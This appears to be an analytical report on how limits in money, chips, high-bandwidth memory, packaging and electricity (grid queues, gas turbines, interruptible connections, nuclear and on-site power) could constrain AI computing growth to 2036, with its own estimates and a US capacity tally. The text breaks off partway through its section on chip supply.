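# Scenarios for how the compute and energy limits on AI resolve by 2036

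## How money, chips and electricity become AI computing

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in large buildings called data centres. Developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, have improved them partly by using more computing each year. This requires more chips, buildings and electricity, along with the money and permits to provide them. By 2026 the build-out had grown large enough to strain the industries that supply it. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply and demand, describes companies competing for electricity, grid connections, factory capacity, chips and capital at the same time.

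How fast AI can grow up to 2036 depends in part on which of money, chips and electricity runs short, and for how long. Published forecasts differ widely, but some of the difference is only in what they measure. One forecaster counts the power the computers draw, while another counts the power the whole site draws.

### From capital spending to a running model

The chain starts with capital spending, meaning money for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, and the IEA expects this to rise by another 75% in 2026. A cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computing equipment, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power plant. A one-gigawatt (million-kilowatt) site therefore costs $40 billion to $50 billion (own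 arithmetic).

Much of this money buys AI accelerators, processors that carry out a very large number of calculations in parallel. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies such as Nvidia design them, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. A processor alone is of little use for AI because it would be idle most of the time for lack of data. Memory makers therefore supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. A factory step called advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Manufacturers then build these units into servers and mount the servers in racks. By 2027, according to the IEA, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak power demand of 65 households.

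The racks need electricity and a building with cooling, backup power and transformers. Most developers prefer to get electricity from the public grid, which requires a grid connection, meaning the approval and equipment that let a site draw power. Some build power plants at the site instead, which is called on-site generation. An operator can run a model only when the chips, building and power are all in the same place.

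These inputs have very different lead times, meaning the delay between committing money to a project and getting something from it. A new chip factory takes about two years, while the wait for a grid connection can reach five to ten years in many places. A company can therefore end up with chips it cannot plug in, or with a powered building and no chips to put in it. The input whose shortage limits how fast computing can grow is called the binding limit, and adding more of the other inputs does not help.

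### Calculations, power and energy

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one calculation, such as a multiplication of two decimal numbers. The number of FLOP measures how much work was done, while FLOP per second measures speed. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and its owner runs it at 40% of that speed. It does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and 100,000 such chips do about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute. Installed AI computing is the combined speed, in FLOP per second, of all the AI chips in operation, whatever their owners use them for.

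Electricity is also measured in two units. A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a site can draw electricity, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount consumed over a period. Drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW (own arithmetic). Their capacity is roughly twice that, because operators fill new sites with servers gradually, keep spare equipment in case of failure, and don't run servers at full load all the time. Converting a capacity forecast from gigawatts to terawatt-hours by assuming constant full use therefore overstates consumption by about a factor of two.

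Capacity figures also depend on whether they cover the whole site, its computing equipment or only its GPUs. Cooling, power conversion and lighting also use electricity, and engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness, which is the electricity used by the whole site divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. The IEA gives ratios of about 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. At a ratio of 1.2, a site that draws 1 GW has about 830 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. GPUs use only part of that, because other processors, networking and the rest of each server also need power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of estimates from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts GPUs at about 40% of the power used in an AI data centre, so 1 GW of GPUs needs a site of about 2.5 GW.

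Forecasters do not always state which of these figures they mean. Epoch AI ranks the largest sites by the power of their computing equipment. The IEA expects companies to add about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. That figure leaves out cooling, and if the sites draw 1.2 times as much power as their servers, they would need 24 GW. The IEA also distinguishes a site's installed capacity from its maximum designed capacity, which assumes a full building running at its limits. Developers tend to announce the larger number. Here AI capacity means the electrical power, in gigawatts, that data centres built for AI can draw.

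### Training, experiments and inference

Companies use the same chips for training, inference and research. In training, the developer creates a model by feeding it large volumes of data and adjusting its internal settings step by step. Inference means running the finished model to answer users or do work. Experimental compute is the computing used for research trials, such as testing a new training method at small scale before committing to a full run. The IEA defines only training and inference, so its figures don't show research separately.

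Training a frontier model uses many chips at once, and they must constantly exchange results. Developers therefore prefer to keep them at one site, so the size of the largest site matters as well as the world total. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Its researchers have also outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but they expect developers to build sites of several gigawatts before resorting to that.

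Inference is easier to spread out than training, because one request needs only a small group of chips. According to the IEA, inference already accounts for most of the energy that AI uses. The IEA's indicative figures for GPU electricity range from about 0.05 watt-hours for a short text from a mid-sized model to about 50 watt-hours for lengthy reasoning by an agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps. Because this range is a thousandfold, a shift toward heavier tasks can raise total consumption even while the energy for any given task falls.

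Because the three uses have different needs, a shortage can affect one use but not another. If developers cannot get very large grid connections, training suffers first, while inference can move to smaller sites. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits new AI servers for all three uses. When chips in general are scarce, a company has to choose between serving paying customers and doing research that may bring in money later, and a company short of revenue will probably cut the research. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because capacity and sales could keep rising while experimental compute, on which much of the progress in methods depends, did not grow.

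### Capacity and consumption in late 2026

The most recent baseline is the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), which reports the outlook's figures, data centres of all kinds now have 120 GW of capacity, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, including 90 GW for AI. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% that year, compared with 3% for total electricity demand, and that use at AI-focused sites grew by 50%.

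| Quantity | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity, world | about 30 GW | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of all data centres | 120 GW | late 2026 | IEA, via Tom's Hardware |
| Expected addition, all data centres | 120 GW, of which 90 GW for AI | by 2030 | IEA, via Tom's Hardware |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 485 TWh | 2025 | IEA |
| The same, April 2026 projection | 950 TWh | 2030 | IEA |
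| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | about 150 TWh (own arithmetic) | 2025 | derived from IEA |
| The same, April 2026 projection | about 465 TWh | 2030 | IEA |

The IEA also tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites by satellite. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and the IEA expects it to reach about 50 GW once they are complete. The 17 GW covers only these sites, although some journalists have presented it as the AI capacity of the whole world. The IEA calls it the sites' "inferred potential capacity", as Asianet Newsable (2026) reports, and Epoch AI's estimate for the world was already about 30 GW nine months earlier. "Potential" also seems to mean what the sites could draw, which may be more than they draw today. Completing all 93 would add some 33 GW, a little over a third of the 90 GW that the IEA expects for AI (own arithmetic), so the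 rest has to come from other sites.

Reports also differ on electricity consumption in 2030, with some giving 950 TWh and others 1,000 TWh, both from the IEA. The lower figure is the central projection from April 2026, and the higher one, according to Asianet Newsable, is from the Stated Policies Scenario in the November outlook. They differ by about 5%, and each is roughly double the 2025 level. The IEA's alternative cases differ by much more, especially after 2030.

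### The growth sum

Two rates are enough for a first estimate of how fast computing can grow:

growth of installed AI computing = growth of AI capacity × growth of performance per watt

Each rate is a yearly multiple, so 1.32x means growth of 32% a year. Performance per watt is the FLOP per second a chip delivers for each watt it draws. The calculation assumes that chips' share of a site's power stays about the same.

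The IEA estimates that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade, doubling every 2.1 to 2.6 years. Epoch AI estimates roughly 40%, but the two figures are not fully independent because the IEA used Epoch AI's hardware data. The gains have been uneven and are gradually slowing as transistors get harder to shrink. Both estimates also describe the newest chips, while the installed stock includes older ones and improves with a delay. The IEA also notes that memory access and moving data between chips use a growing share of the energy, so a better processor improves the whole system by less than its own specification implies. For these reasons, 40% is better read as the top of the range than as the middle.

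Adding the IEA's 90 GW to Epoch AI's 30 GW at the end of 2025 gives 120 GW of capacity at the end of 2030, a fourfold increase in five years, or about 1.32x a year. Performance per watt also improves by 1.3x to 1.4x a year, so installed AI computing grows by 1.7x to 1.85x a year, or about 1.8x. Over the five years it multiplies by 15 to 22. These calculations are this report's own.

This estimate combines two sources that may define AI capacity differently. The IEA classes a data centre as AI-focused if it has large numbers of servers with accelerators, whereas a count based on chips would also include accelerators in general-purpose sites. The dates also differ, since the IEA counts its 90 GW from late 2026 and Epoch AI's figure is for the end of 2025. That difference matters little, because even if AI capacity had already reached 45 GW by late 2026, adding 90 GW by the end of 2030 would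 still mean growth of about 1.3x a year. The IEA's consumption numbers provide a check that doesn't rely on Epoch AI's figure. Growth from about 150 to 465 TWh is about 1.25x a year, and with the same gain in performance per watt, computing grows by about 1.7x a year. The estimate therefore seems robust to the choice of source, at least as a reading of what the IEA expects.

The accuracy of the IEA's forecast depends partly on the computer industry's own projections of server shipments, which the IEA uses to estimate demand over the next five years. The forecast also accounts for shortages. Bottlenecks in advanced packaging, memory chips and power equipment "moderate our outlook", in the IEA's words as quoted by Asianet Newsable. The 1.8x figure therefore doesn't measure how fast companies would build if they could get everything they ordered.

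That is slower than the recent rate. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025, which, with the same hardware gains, implies that computing grew about twofold that year. The compute used to train frontier models has grown much faster, at roughly 5x a year. Part of that growth came from electricity, as Epoch AI finds that the power needed to train a frontier model has been doubling annually. With hardware 40% more efficient each year, doubling the power yields 2.8x the compute. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must have come from other sources, such as longer training runs, fuller use of the chips or less precise arithmetic that chips can do faster.

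Training compute can grow faster than installed computing only while the largest run uses a rising share of the world's chips or runs for longer. If training compute grows 5x a year and installed computing grows 1.8x, that share would rise almost threefold every year, assuming runs stay the same length. Starting from one-fiftieth of all installed AI computing, the largest run would require all of it in less than four years (own arithmetic). Developers also need computing for customers and experiments, so the growth of training compute would have to slow well before that point. If capacity grows as the IEA expects, the 5x trend cannot last to 2030 unless the largest run starts with a very small share.

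If compute grows more slowly, capability may not slow as much, because developers also find ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. This is called algorithmic progress, and compute multiplied by the gain from it is called effective compute. If methods improved twofold in a year while compute grew 1.8x, effective compute would grow 3.6x. Research that the IEA cites suggests that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is faster than the twofold yearly gain in this example. These gains don't require new power plants, but researchers find them largely by running experiments on the same installed chips.

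## Estimating how much electricity data centres can get, and when

The 1.8x estimate assumes that AI capacity grows by about 1.3x a year, and a data centre adds capacity only once it has electricity. In the United States, requests for grid connections add up to several times what anyone will build, and developers have announced far more power plants than they have started, so neither total is a reliable guide to supply. Lead times are a better starting point, since a company that orders a large gas turbine today may not receive it until after 2030.

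### From request to connection

A developer first applies to the local utility or to the grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network across a region. The application states how much power the site will draw and when. Texas also requires proof that the applicant controls the land.

The operator then studies whether the network can serve the new site in the most demanding hours of the year without overloading lines or running short of generation. PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest US grid, has asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve a 12-month study that covers large users and new power plants together. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM describes this in its filing as twice as fast as the current process, which implies that the current process takes about two years. PJM expects to open the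 first application window in late November 2027, so the first results would arrive around the end of 2028.

If the study finds a weak point, the utility has to strengthen the network, sometimes with a new line. The IEA reported in 2025 that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. A large site needs its own transformers to bring the voltage down to a usable level, and the wait for them is two to three years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the IEA's 2026 findings. Factories are expanding, but slowly. Siemens plans to raise its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

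| Step | Current lead time |
|---|---|
| Application and proof of site control | some months (own estimate) |
| Grid study | about two years at PJM, one year under its proposal |
| New transmission line, where the study requires one | four to eight years |
| Transformers | two to three years |
| Testing and permission to draw power | some months (own estimate), longer if regulators intervene |

A developer can shorten the total wait by ordering transformers during the study, at the risk of paying for equipment it can't use. A site beside a strong substation might then connect in three or four years, while one that needs a new line would take six to ten (own arithmetic). *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports similar waits in practice, of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre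 market. Many developers still plan on one to two years. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that an energy specialist at the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of projects to miss that schedule.

### Why the queue overstates demand

In August 2026 the queue at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, held more than 1,800 projects with a combined demand of 474 GW. The grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, has said that much of the new demand will never arrive (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

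Duplicate requests are one reason the queue overstates demand. Applying costs little compared with the value of an early connection, so a developer that wants one 500 MW site may apply in four places and build wherever it can connect first. The queue then includes 2 GW of demand for a 500 MW project. Other applicants are speculators who have land but no customer and hope to sell the site once it has a place in the queue. Texas now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, though a developer could still have another application open in Ohio.

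Analysts can discount the queue by checking which applicants have made commitments. ERCOT sorted its applicants this way in September, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It conditionally placed 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its top tier and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second tier, and excluded 373 (302.2 GW) from its first group study. The top tier is about 13% of the capacity ERCOT sorted (own arithmetic), but it would still equal almost three-quarters of the state's record peak. The top tier is more useful as a ceiling for 2030 than as a forecast. ERCOT also suspended the group study and new approvals for large data centres in August, during a state audit, and by late November there was no public sign that it had resumed them.

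Another method is to start from what the equipment industry can ship, as the IEA does for servers. *Scaling Intelligence*, a 2025 white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power-industry research body, compared estimates based on chip deliveries, capital spending and known construction projects. The estimates were broadly similar, and the paper concluded that US AI capacity could exceed 50 GW by 2030. Its starting figure of 5 GW in mid-2025 now looks low, because Epoch AI later put the world total at about 30 GW at the end of that year. The 2030 figure is still a useful check because it doesn't depend on the queues.

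### What a year of delay costs

Companies will pay a lot to avoid the queue, because electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. This report's own calculation assumes that a data centre costs $45,000 per kilowatt, the middle of the IEA's range, and that its owner needs 20% of that each year, or $9,000 per kilowatt, to cover wear, obsolescence and a return on the investment. If the site runs at 80% of its maximum demand on average, each kilowatt uses about 7,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so the building and chips cost nearly $1,300 per megawatt-hour (MWh) used. Electricity at $100 per MWh adds little to that, and paying $50 more per MWh raises the total by about 4%.

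This fits CSIS's 2025 finding that developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price. The AI company xAI, for example, rented portable gas generators for its site in Memphis, although their electricity cost far more than a large power plant's. Delay costs a company less if it has not yet bought its chips, since it loses a year of revenue but has no expensive equipment standing idle.

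The costs per MWh below for new power sources are also this report's own estimates. They assume a yearly capital charge of 10% and, for plants at the data centre, the same 7,000 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt. They are rough, but good enough to compare the options.

### Gas plants at the data centre

A developer with a pipeline nearby can put a gas turbine, which burns fuel to spin a generator, next to the data centre. In August 2026, Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects, counted 189 GW of planned US gas capacity intended to power data centres directly, up from 97 GW at the end of 2025. Texas accounts for 77 GW of the plans. Only 16.9 GW of the national total was under construction, according to *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* by Martos, who runs the organisation's gas plant tracker. Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly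 doubled* reports that Martos considers it nearly impossible to separate the serious proposals from the fanciful ones.

Other trackers give lower totals. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reports that the research firm Cleanview found 97 GW planned at about 60 data centres, with only about 2 GW running. The IEA had earlier counted 70 GW of proposals for on-site power, of which 5.6 GW was under construction. The counts cover different months and possibly different kinds of project, but in both the IEA's and Global Energy Monitor's data, developers had begun building less than a tenth of the capacity. That share may be rising. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by October, Cleanview's total had passed 100 GW and the amount under construction had roughly quadrupled since June.

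The main obstacle is the wait for gas turbines. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait at about two years in 2021 and almost five in 2025. A government laboratory found similar waits for some large turbines, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. By November 2026 Wood Mackenzie's average for the United States had reached six years, according to Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that GE Vernova, one of the three dominant makers, had a backlog of 116 GW in July and was taking reservations for 2031. Siemens had a backlog of nearly 70 GW. Together the two backlogs equal almost three years of world production (own arithmetic).

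Analysts disagree about when the turbine shortage will ease. Wood Mackenzie predicted in February that waits would start to fall by 2027 as new factory capacity opened. The bank Jefferies expects factories to be able to produce about 87 GW of turbines in 2028, up from 60–70 GW now, but expects demand of 129 GW that year, so the backlog would still be growing. Waits also rose from five to six years during 2026, which is some evidence against Wood Mackenzie's forecast, although waits can keep rising until shortly before new factories open.

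Developers have therefore turned to other generators. Global Energy Monitor counts 45 GW of piston engines in plans for US data centres, more than three times as much as six months earlier. The Finnish manufacturer Wartsila has sold about 3 GW of gas engines to US data centres since spring 2025. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines, totalling 650 MW. A specialist at EPRI put the wait for smaller turbines at 18 to 36 months in March, but a broker told Reuters in November that new 14.5 MW units would take five years. Used turbines are available sooner and cost $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt, compared with $2 million to $2.5 million for new ones. However, some have unclear maintenance records or little working life left.

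A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and servicing. The IEA calculates that on-site gas plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand they serve. At the prices for new turbines, such a plant costs $2,600 to $4,250 per kilowatt of demand. Its electricity then costs roughly $80 to $105 per MWh, assuming gas at $4 per million British thermal units (the usual US pricing unit) and including about $7 per MWh for maintenance. A plant that lets a finished data centre open six months earlier more than recovers its cost.

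Computing demand can change faster than on-site gas generators can follow. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* cites an IEA case in which a block of servers used for training went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Batteries have to absorb such jumps. Regulators can also refuse air permits, and neighbours can sue, as the civil rights group NAACP has sued xAI over turbines in Mississippi. Where a plant supplies only part of a site's power, PJM wants to let the customer subtract no more than 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid demand. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that this route is reliably faster at scale.

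### The 2026 gas price shock

A gas plant also exposes a data centre to fuel prices for decades. During the Middle East crisis in 2026, disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz temporarily cut the world's supply of liquefied natural gas by nearly 20%. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose to their highest level since the energy crisis of 2022–2023. The IEA reports that average wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier.

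Gas prices hardly changed in the United States during the crisis. US plants burn mostly domestic gas, and export terminals can liquefy only a limited amount, so a shortage abroad raises the US price less than the price in importing countries. The crisis therefore widened the advantage of US sites over European and Japanese ones. This protection could weaken as new North American export terminals tie the domestic market more closely to the world market. Each extra $1 per million British thermal units adds about $9 per MWh to the cost of power from an on-site turbine (own arithmetic). Even a doubling of the assumed $4 gas price would add only $36 per MWh, which most AI data centres could afford. In a long shortage, competition for gas with plants that supply the public might be a bigger problem, because governments would probably protect households first.

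### Fuel cells, solar power and reactors

A fuel cell turns gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. It needs less fuel than a small turbine and creates less local air pollution, and a site can add units in small blocks. Deliveries have taken about a year or less, since fuel cells don't need the large castings that hold up turbine production. Bloom Energy, the main US supplier, said in 2025 that it would double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. That capacity limits how much power fuel cells can add until more factories open. At an assumed $4,000 per kilowatt, with some spare units and regular replacement of worn cells, the electricity would cost about $115 per MWh. The main risks are cell wear and dependence on one supplier.

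Solar panels and batteries can be delivered sooner than turbines, and a developer with land and permits could build a large installation in two to three years. Running a data centre on them through the night and dark winter weeks is difficult. In a sunny region, each kilowatt of demand might need 4 kilowatts of panels and 12 kilowatt-hours of batteries. At $1,200 per kilowatt for the panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for the batteries, electricity would cost about $105 per MWh. Adding gas engines for long cloudy spells raises the cost to about $130 per MWh, and the developer still has to obtain the engines. A 1 GW site would also need roughly 100 square kilometres of panels.

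According to CSIS, PJM counts a solar farm at only 13% of its rated output when it plans for peak demand, compared with 78% for gas and 95% for nuclear. Solar panels can therefore replace few of the generators at a gas-powered site, though they do cut its fuel bill.

Nuclear plants run steadily, which suits data centres, but few can start before 2030. In 2025 CSIS identified three US reactors, totalling about 2.2 GW, that their owners had scheduled or were considering for restart: Three Mile Island Unit 1, Palisades and Duane Arnold. All other retired reactors are too far into demolition to restart. A restart takes around four years and can take longer if inspectors find worn parts. Improvements at working plants could add about 3 GW more.

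New reactors will contribute mainly in the 2030s. Technology companies have signed conditional agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to Modern Power Systems. Manufacturers hope to build these reactors in series, but the agreements don't oblige anyone to build them, and CSIS expects no significant contribution before the mid-2030s. If the reactors cost $10,000 per kilowatt to build, the upper end of the range implied by the IEA's comparison with data centres, their electricity would cost about $150 per MWh. The first plants of a new design often run late and over budget. The reactor companies also depend heavily on AI demand, so a fall in AI investment could end projects that were otherwise on schedule.

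### Accepting cuts at peak hours

A grid must have enough generation and lines for its highest demand, which usually comes on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. During most other hours, part of that equipment is idle. Suppose demand on a grid peaks at 100 GW but exceeds 95 GW in only 40 hours of the year. A new 5 GW data centre that shuts down in those 40 hours needs no new power plants, and it loses less than half a percent of its operating time.

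*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates how much new load US grids could accept without exceeding their past peaks, if the new users cut back whenever supply would otherwise fall short. It adds a constant new load to the hourly demand in each of 22 grid regions, which together serve about 95% of the country's peak demand. The regions had room for 76 GW if the new users cut 0.25% of their yearly consumption, 98 GW if they cut 0.5%, and 126 GW if they cut 1%. Cuts lasted about two hours on average, and most were partial.

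This is consistent with CSIS's view that the country has effectively no spare generating capacity and that each new gigawatt of data centre demand needs a matching gigawatt of supply. CSIS was describing peak hours, while Norris and colleagues were describing the rest. Their study leaves out bottlenecks on individual lines, so a region with spare generation may be unable to deliver it to a particular site. Any new user that insists on full service at the peak also takes some of the spare capacity, as does growth in demand from homes and factories.

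The cuts cost little. A loss of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of full operation a year. At $9,000 per kilowatt, that costs about $3 for every MWh the site uses (own arithmetic). The operator can often avoid this loss by running backup generators or batteries. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, mostly to smooth rapid swings, and these could also cover brief cuts.

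Until recently grid operators offered few contracts of this kind. In June 2026 FERC ordered six of them to justify or change their rules for large users, and their replies include several new services. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes flexibility as one of the main themes. At PJM, a customer could connect sooner if it agreed to reduce demand within five minutes of an instruction. One failure would bring a 120-day suspension and a second would end the service, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The Southwest Power Pool, which serves the central plains, has an interruptible service that customers can use for up to seven years while they wait for a full connection. It also proposes a service that would cut users off completely whenever local prices exceeded $25 per MWh,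 a low threshold that could mean frequent interruptions.

PJM hopes to introduce its new services from March 2027, but FERC could still refuse. In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to curtail large users that had not brought matching new generation (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It said the plan intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory. The new services may be easier to approve because they would be voluntary. Data centre operators with customers waiting might also break their agreements during a long heatwave, and grid operators could respond by offering fewer flexible connections. A flexible site would still need transformers, so connecting it would take two to four years.

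### Spreading training over several sites, and into orbit

A training run can use more power than any one site can supply. EPRI estimates that the largest runs used 100–150 MW in 2025, and expects them to need 1–2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Developers can split such a run across several data centres. Each site processes a different part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange the resulting changes to the model over fast fibre links. EPRI reports that developers have already synchronised training across data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

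Splitting a training run across sites makes smaller grid connections useful. Eight sites of 500 MW could train a model that would otherwise need a single 4 GW site, and each could connect to a different substation. Exchanging updates between sites takes time, however, so sites farther apart need either faster links or training methods that exchange updates less often. Sites 50 miles apart are also usually in the same grid region. Spreading the work between them relieves an overloaded local line, but the region still has to generate the same total power. Getting around a regional shortage of power plants would require sites in several regions.

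Some companies propose to avoid the grid by putting data centres in orbit, where a satellite can have sunlight almost all the time. Google researchers on Project Suncatcher estimated in 2025 that launch prices would have to fall from well over $1,000 per kilogram to about $200 before the cost of launching the power supply was comparable to the cost of electricity on Earth. They thought that possible by the mid-2030s. Cooling is also harder in orbit, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and must radiate it. A surface at 60°C radiates about 0.7 kilowatts per square metre from each side, so removing 1 GW requires panels of at least three-quarters of a square kilometre (own arithmetic). Radiation damage and the difficulty of repairs add to the risk. Orbital sites are unlikely to contribute noticeable capacity by 2030.

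### A tally for the United States

The tally below estimates how much additional power each route could deliver to US data centres of all kinds between late 2026 and the end of 2030. The discounts are this report's judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

The estimate for full grid connections starts from new power plants because the connection queues are unreliable. The United States has 52 GW of gas plants under construction, of which 35 GW will not supply data centres directly. If 85% of that 35 GW opens by 2030 and grid planners count it at 78% of its rated output, it adds about 23 GW at peak. Solar farms built at the 2024 rate of 30 GW a year for four years would add another 16 GW, counted at 13% of their rated output as PJM does. Data centres might receive half of this 39 GW, or about 20 GW, with the rest serving other growth and replacing retired coal plants.

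The estimate for interruptible connections is about 10 GW, one-eighth of the 76 GW that Norris and colleagues found. It is much lower because few suitable contracts exist yet and many sites would still need local upgrades.

If developers finish 85% of the 16.9 GW of on-site gas generating capacity under construction and 10% of the remaining 172 GW by 2030, the total will be about 32 GW. Operators need roughly 1.5 GW of capacity for each gigawatt of demand, so this could serve about 21 GW of demand. That is near the middle of the IEA's range of 15–27 GW, but the two estimates are not entirely independent because both use the IEA's figures for spare capacity.

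| Route | Lead time from now | Cost per MWh | GW by end of 2030 (range) | GW by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid connection | 3–10 years | local price | 20 (12–29) | 35–80 |
| Grid connection with cuts at peak | 2–4 years | local price plus about $3 | 10 (4–19) | 15–40 |
| On-site gas turbines and engines | 1.5–3 years for small units, 5–6 for large turbines | $80–105 | 21 (12–32) | 40–80 |
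| Fuel cells | about 1 year | about $115 | 2 (1–4) | 3–15 |
| On-site solar with batteries | 2–3 years | $105–130 | 1 (0–3) | 3–25 |
| Nuclear plants | about 4 years for restarts, around 10 for new plants | about $150 for new plants | 2 (1–4) | 5–15 |
| Orbital data centres | uncertain | uncertain | 0 | 0–1 |
| Total | | | 56 (30–91) | about 100–255 |

If three-quarters of the new capacity goes to AI, the same share as in the IEA's world forecast, US AI capacity grows by about 42 GW by the end of 2030. That is a little under half of the 90 GW that the IEA expects worldwide and broadly consistent with EPRI's projection of more than 50 GW in total, but much less than the queues or the announced gas plants suggest. According to Arshad, the insurance broker Howden calculated that data centres would need about 110 GW from outside the grid by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at its 2025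 level. Howden thinks that unlikely, and it is more than four times the 24 GW in the tally for on-site gas, fuel cells and solar power together.

The total is most sensitive to two assumptions. If developers finish only 5% of the gas plants they have not yet started, instead of 10%, the total falls by about 6 GW. If data centres get a third of the new grid capacity instead of half, it falls by a further 6 or 7 GW. The routes also share some risks. A longer turbine shortage would delay both public power plants and on-site ones, so if one did poorly, the other probably would too. This makes totals near 30 GW more plausible than if the routes were independent.

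The figures for 2036 are less certain because factories have time to expand. The upper figure for on-site gas assumes that US data centres keep taking about 17% of the world's turbines, roughly their current share of orders, and that production stays at the 87 GW a year expected for 2028. The lower figure assumes they take about half as many turbines. New reactors contribute mostly after 2033, and only if companies turn some of the 45 GW of conditional agreements into firm orders. Developers will build the upper amounts only if they can also get enough chips and funding for the sites.

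## Estimating the supply of chips and memory

A site with power still needs chips, and AI chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of four production stages. One company makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and another uses them to make most of the world's advanced processors. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The last stage is advanced packaging.

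HBM and advanced packaging limit the supply of AI chips much more than processor production does. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. A designer that needs more processors can outbid phone makers for existing factory capacity. More packaging requires new production lines, and more HBM requires building new lines or converting ones that now make ordinary memory.

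### The four stages

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the smallest features on a chip, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. ASML delivers a few dozen a year, and buyers wait more than a year (own estimates). Demand for chipmaking equipment of all kinds has grown faster than chipmakers planned. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much as it first estimated, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. A shortage of EUV machines would limit how many processors and memory chips factories can make, so an estimate based on factory output already accounts for the shortage.

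Factories make processors on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across that each hold dozens of large chips. They name each generation of the process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones, and most current AI chips use the 3 nm and 5 nm generations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates world output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers from TSMC's revenue, since TSMC has about 90% of the capacity. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 3.8 million wafers in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024 (own arithmetic).

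TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 20 plants under way, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC will open new 3 nm plants in Tainan in early 2027 and early 2028, and a second plant in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027. Elon Musk aims for volume production at his Terafab project in the second half of 2028, but he concedes the date is very uncertain.

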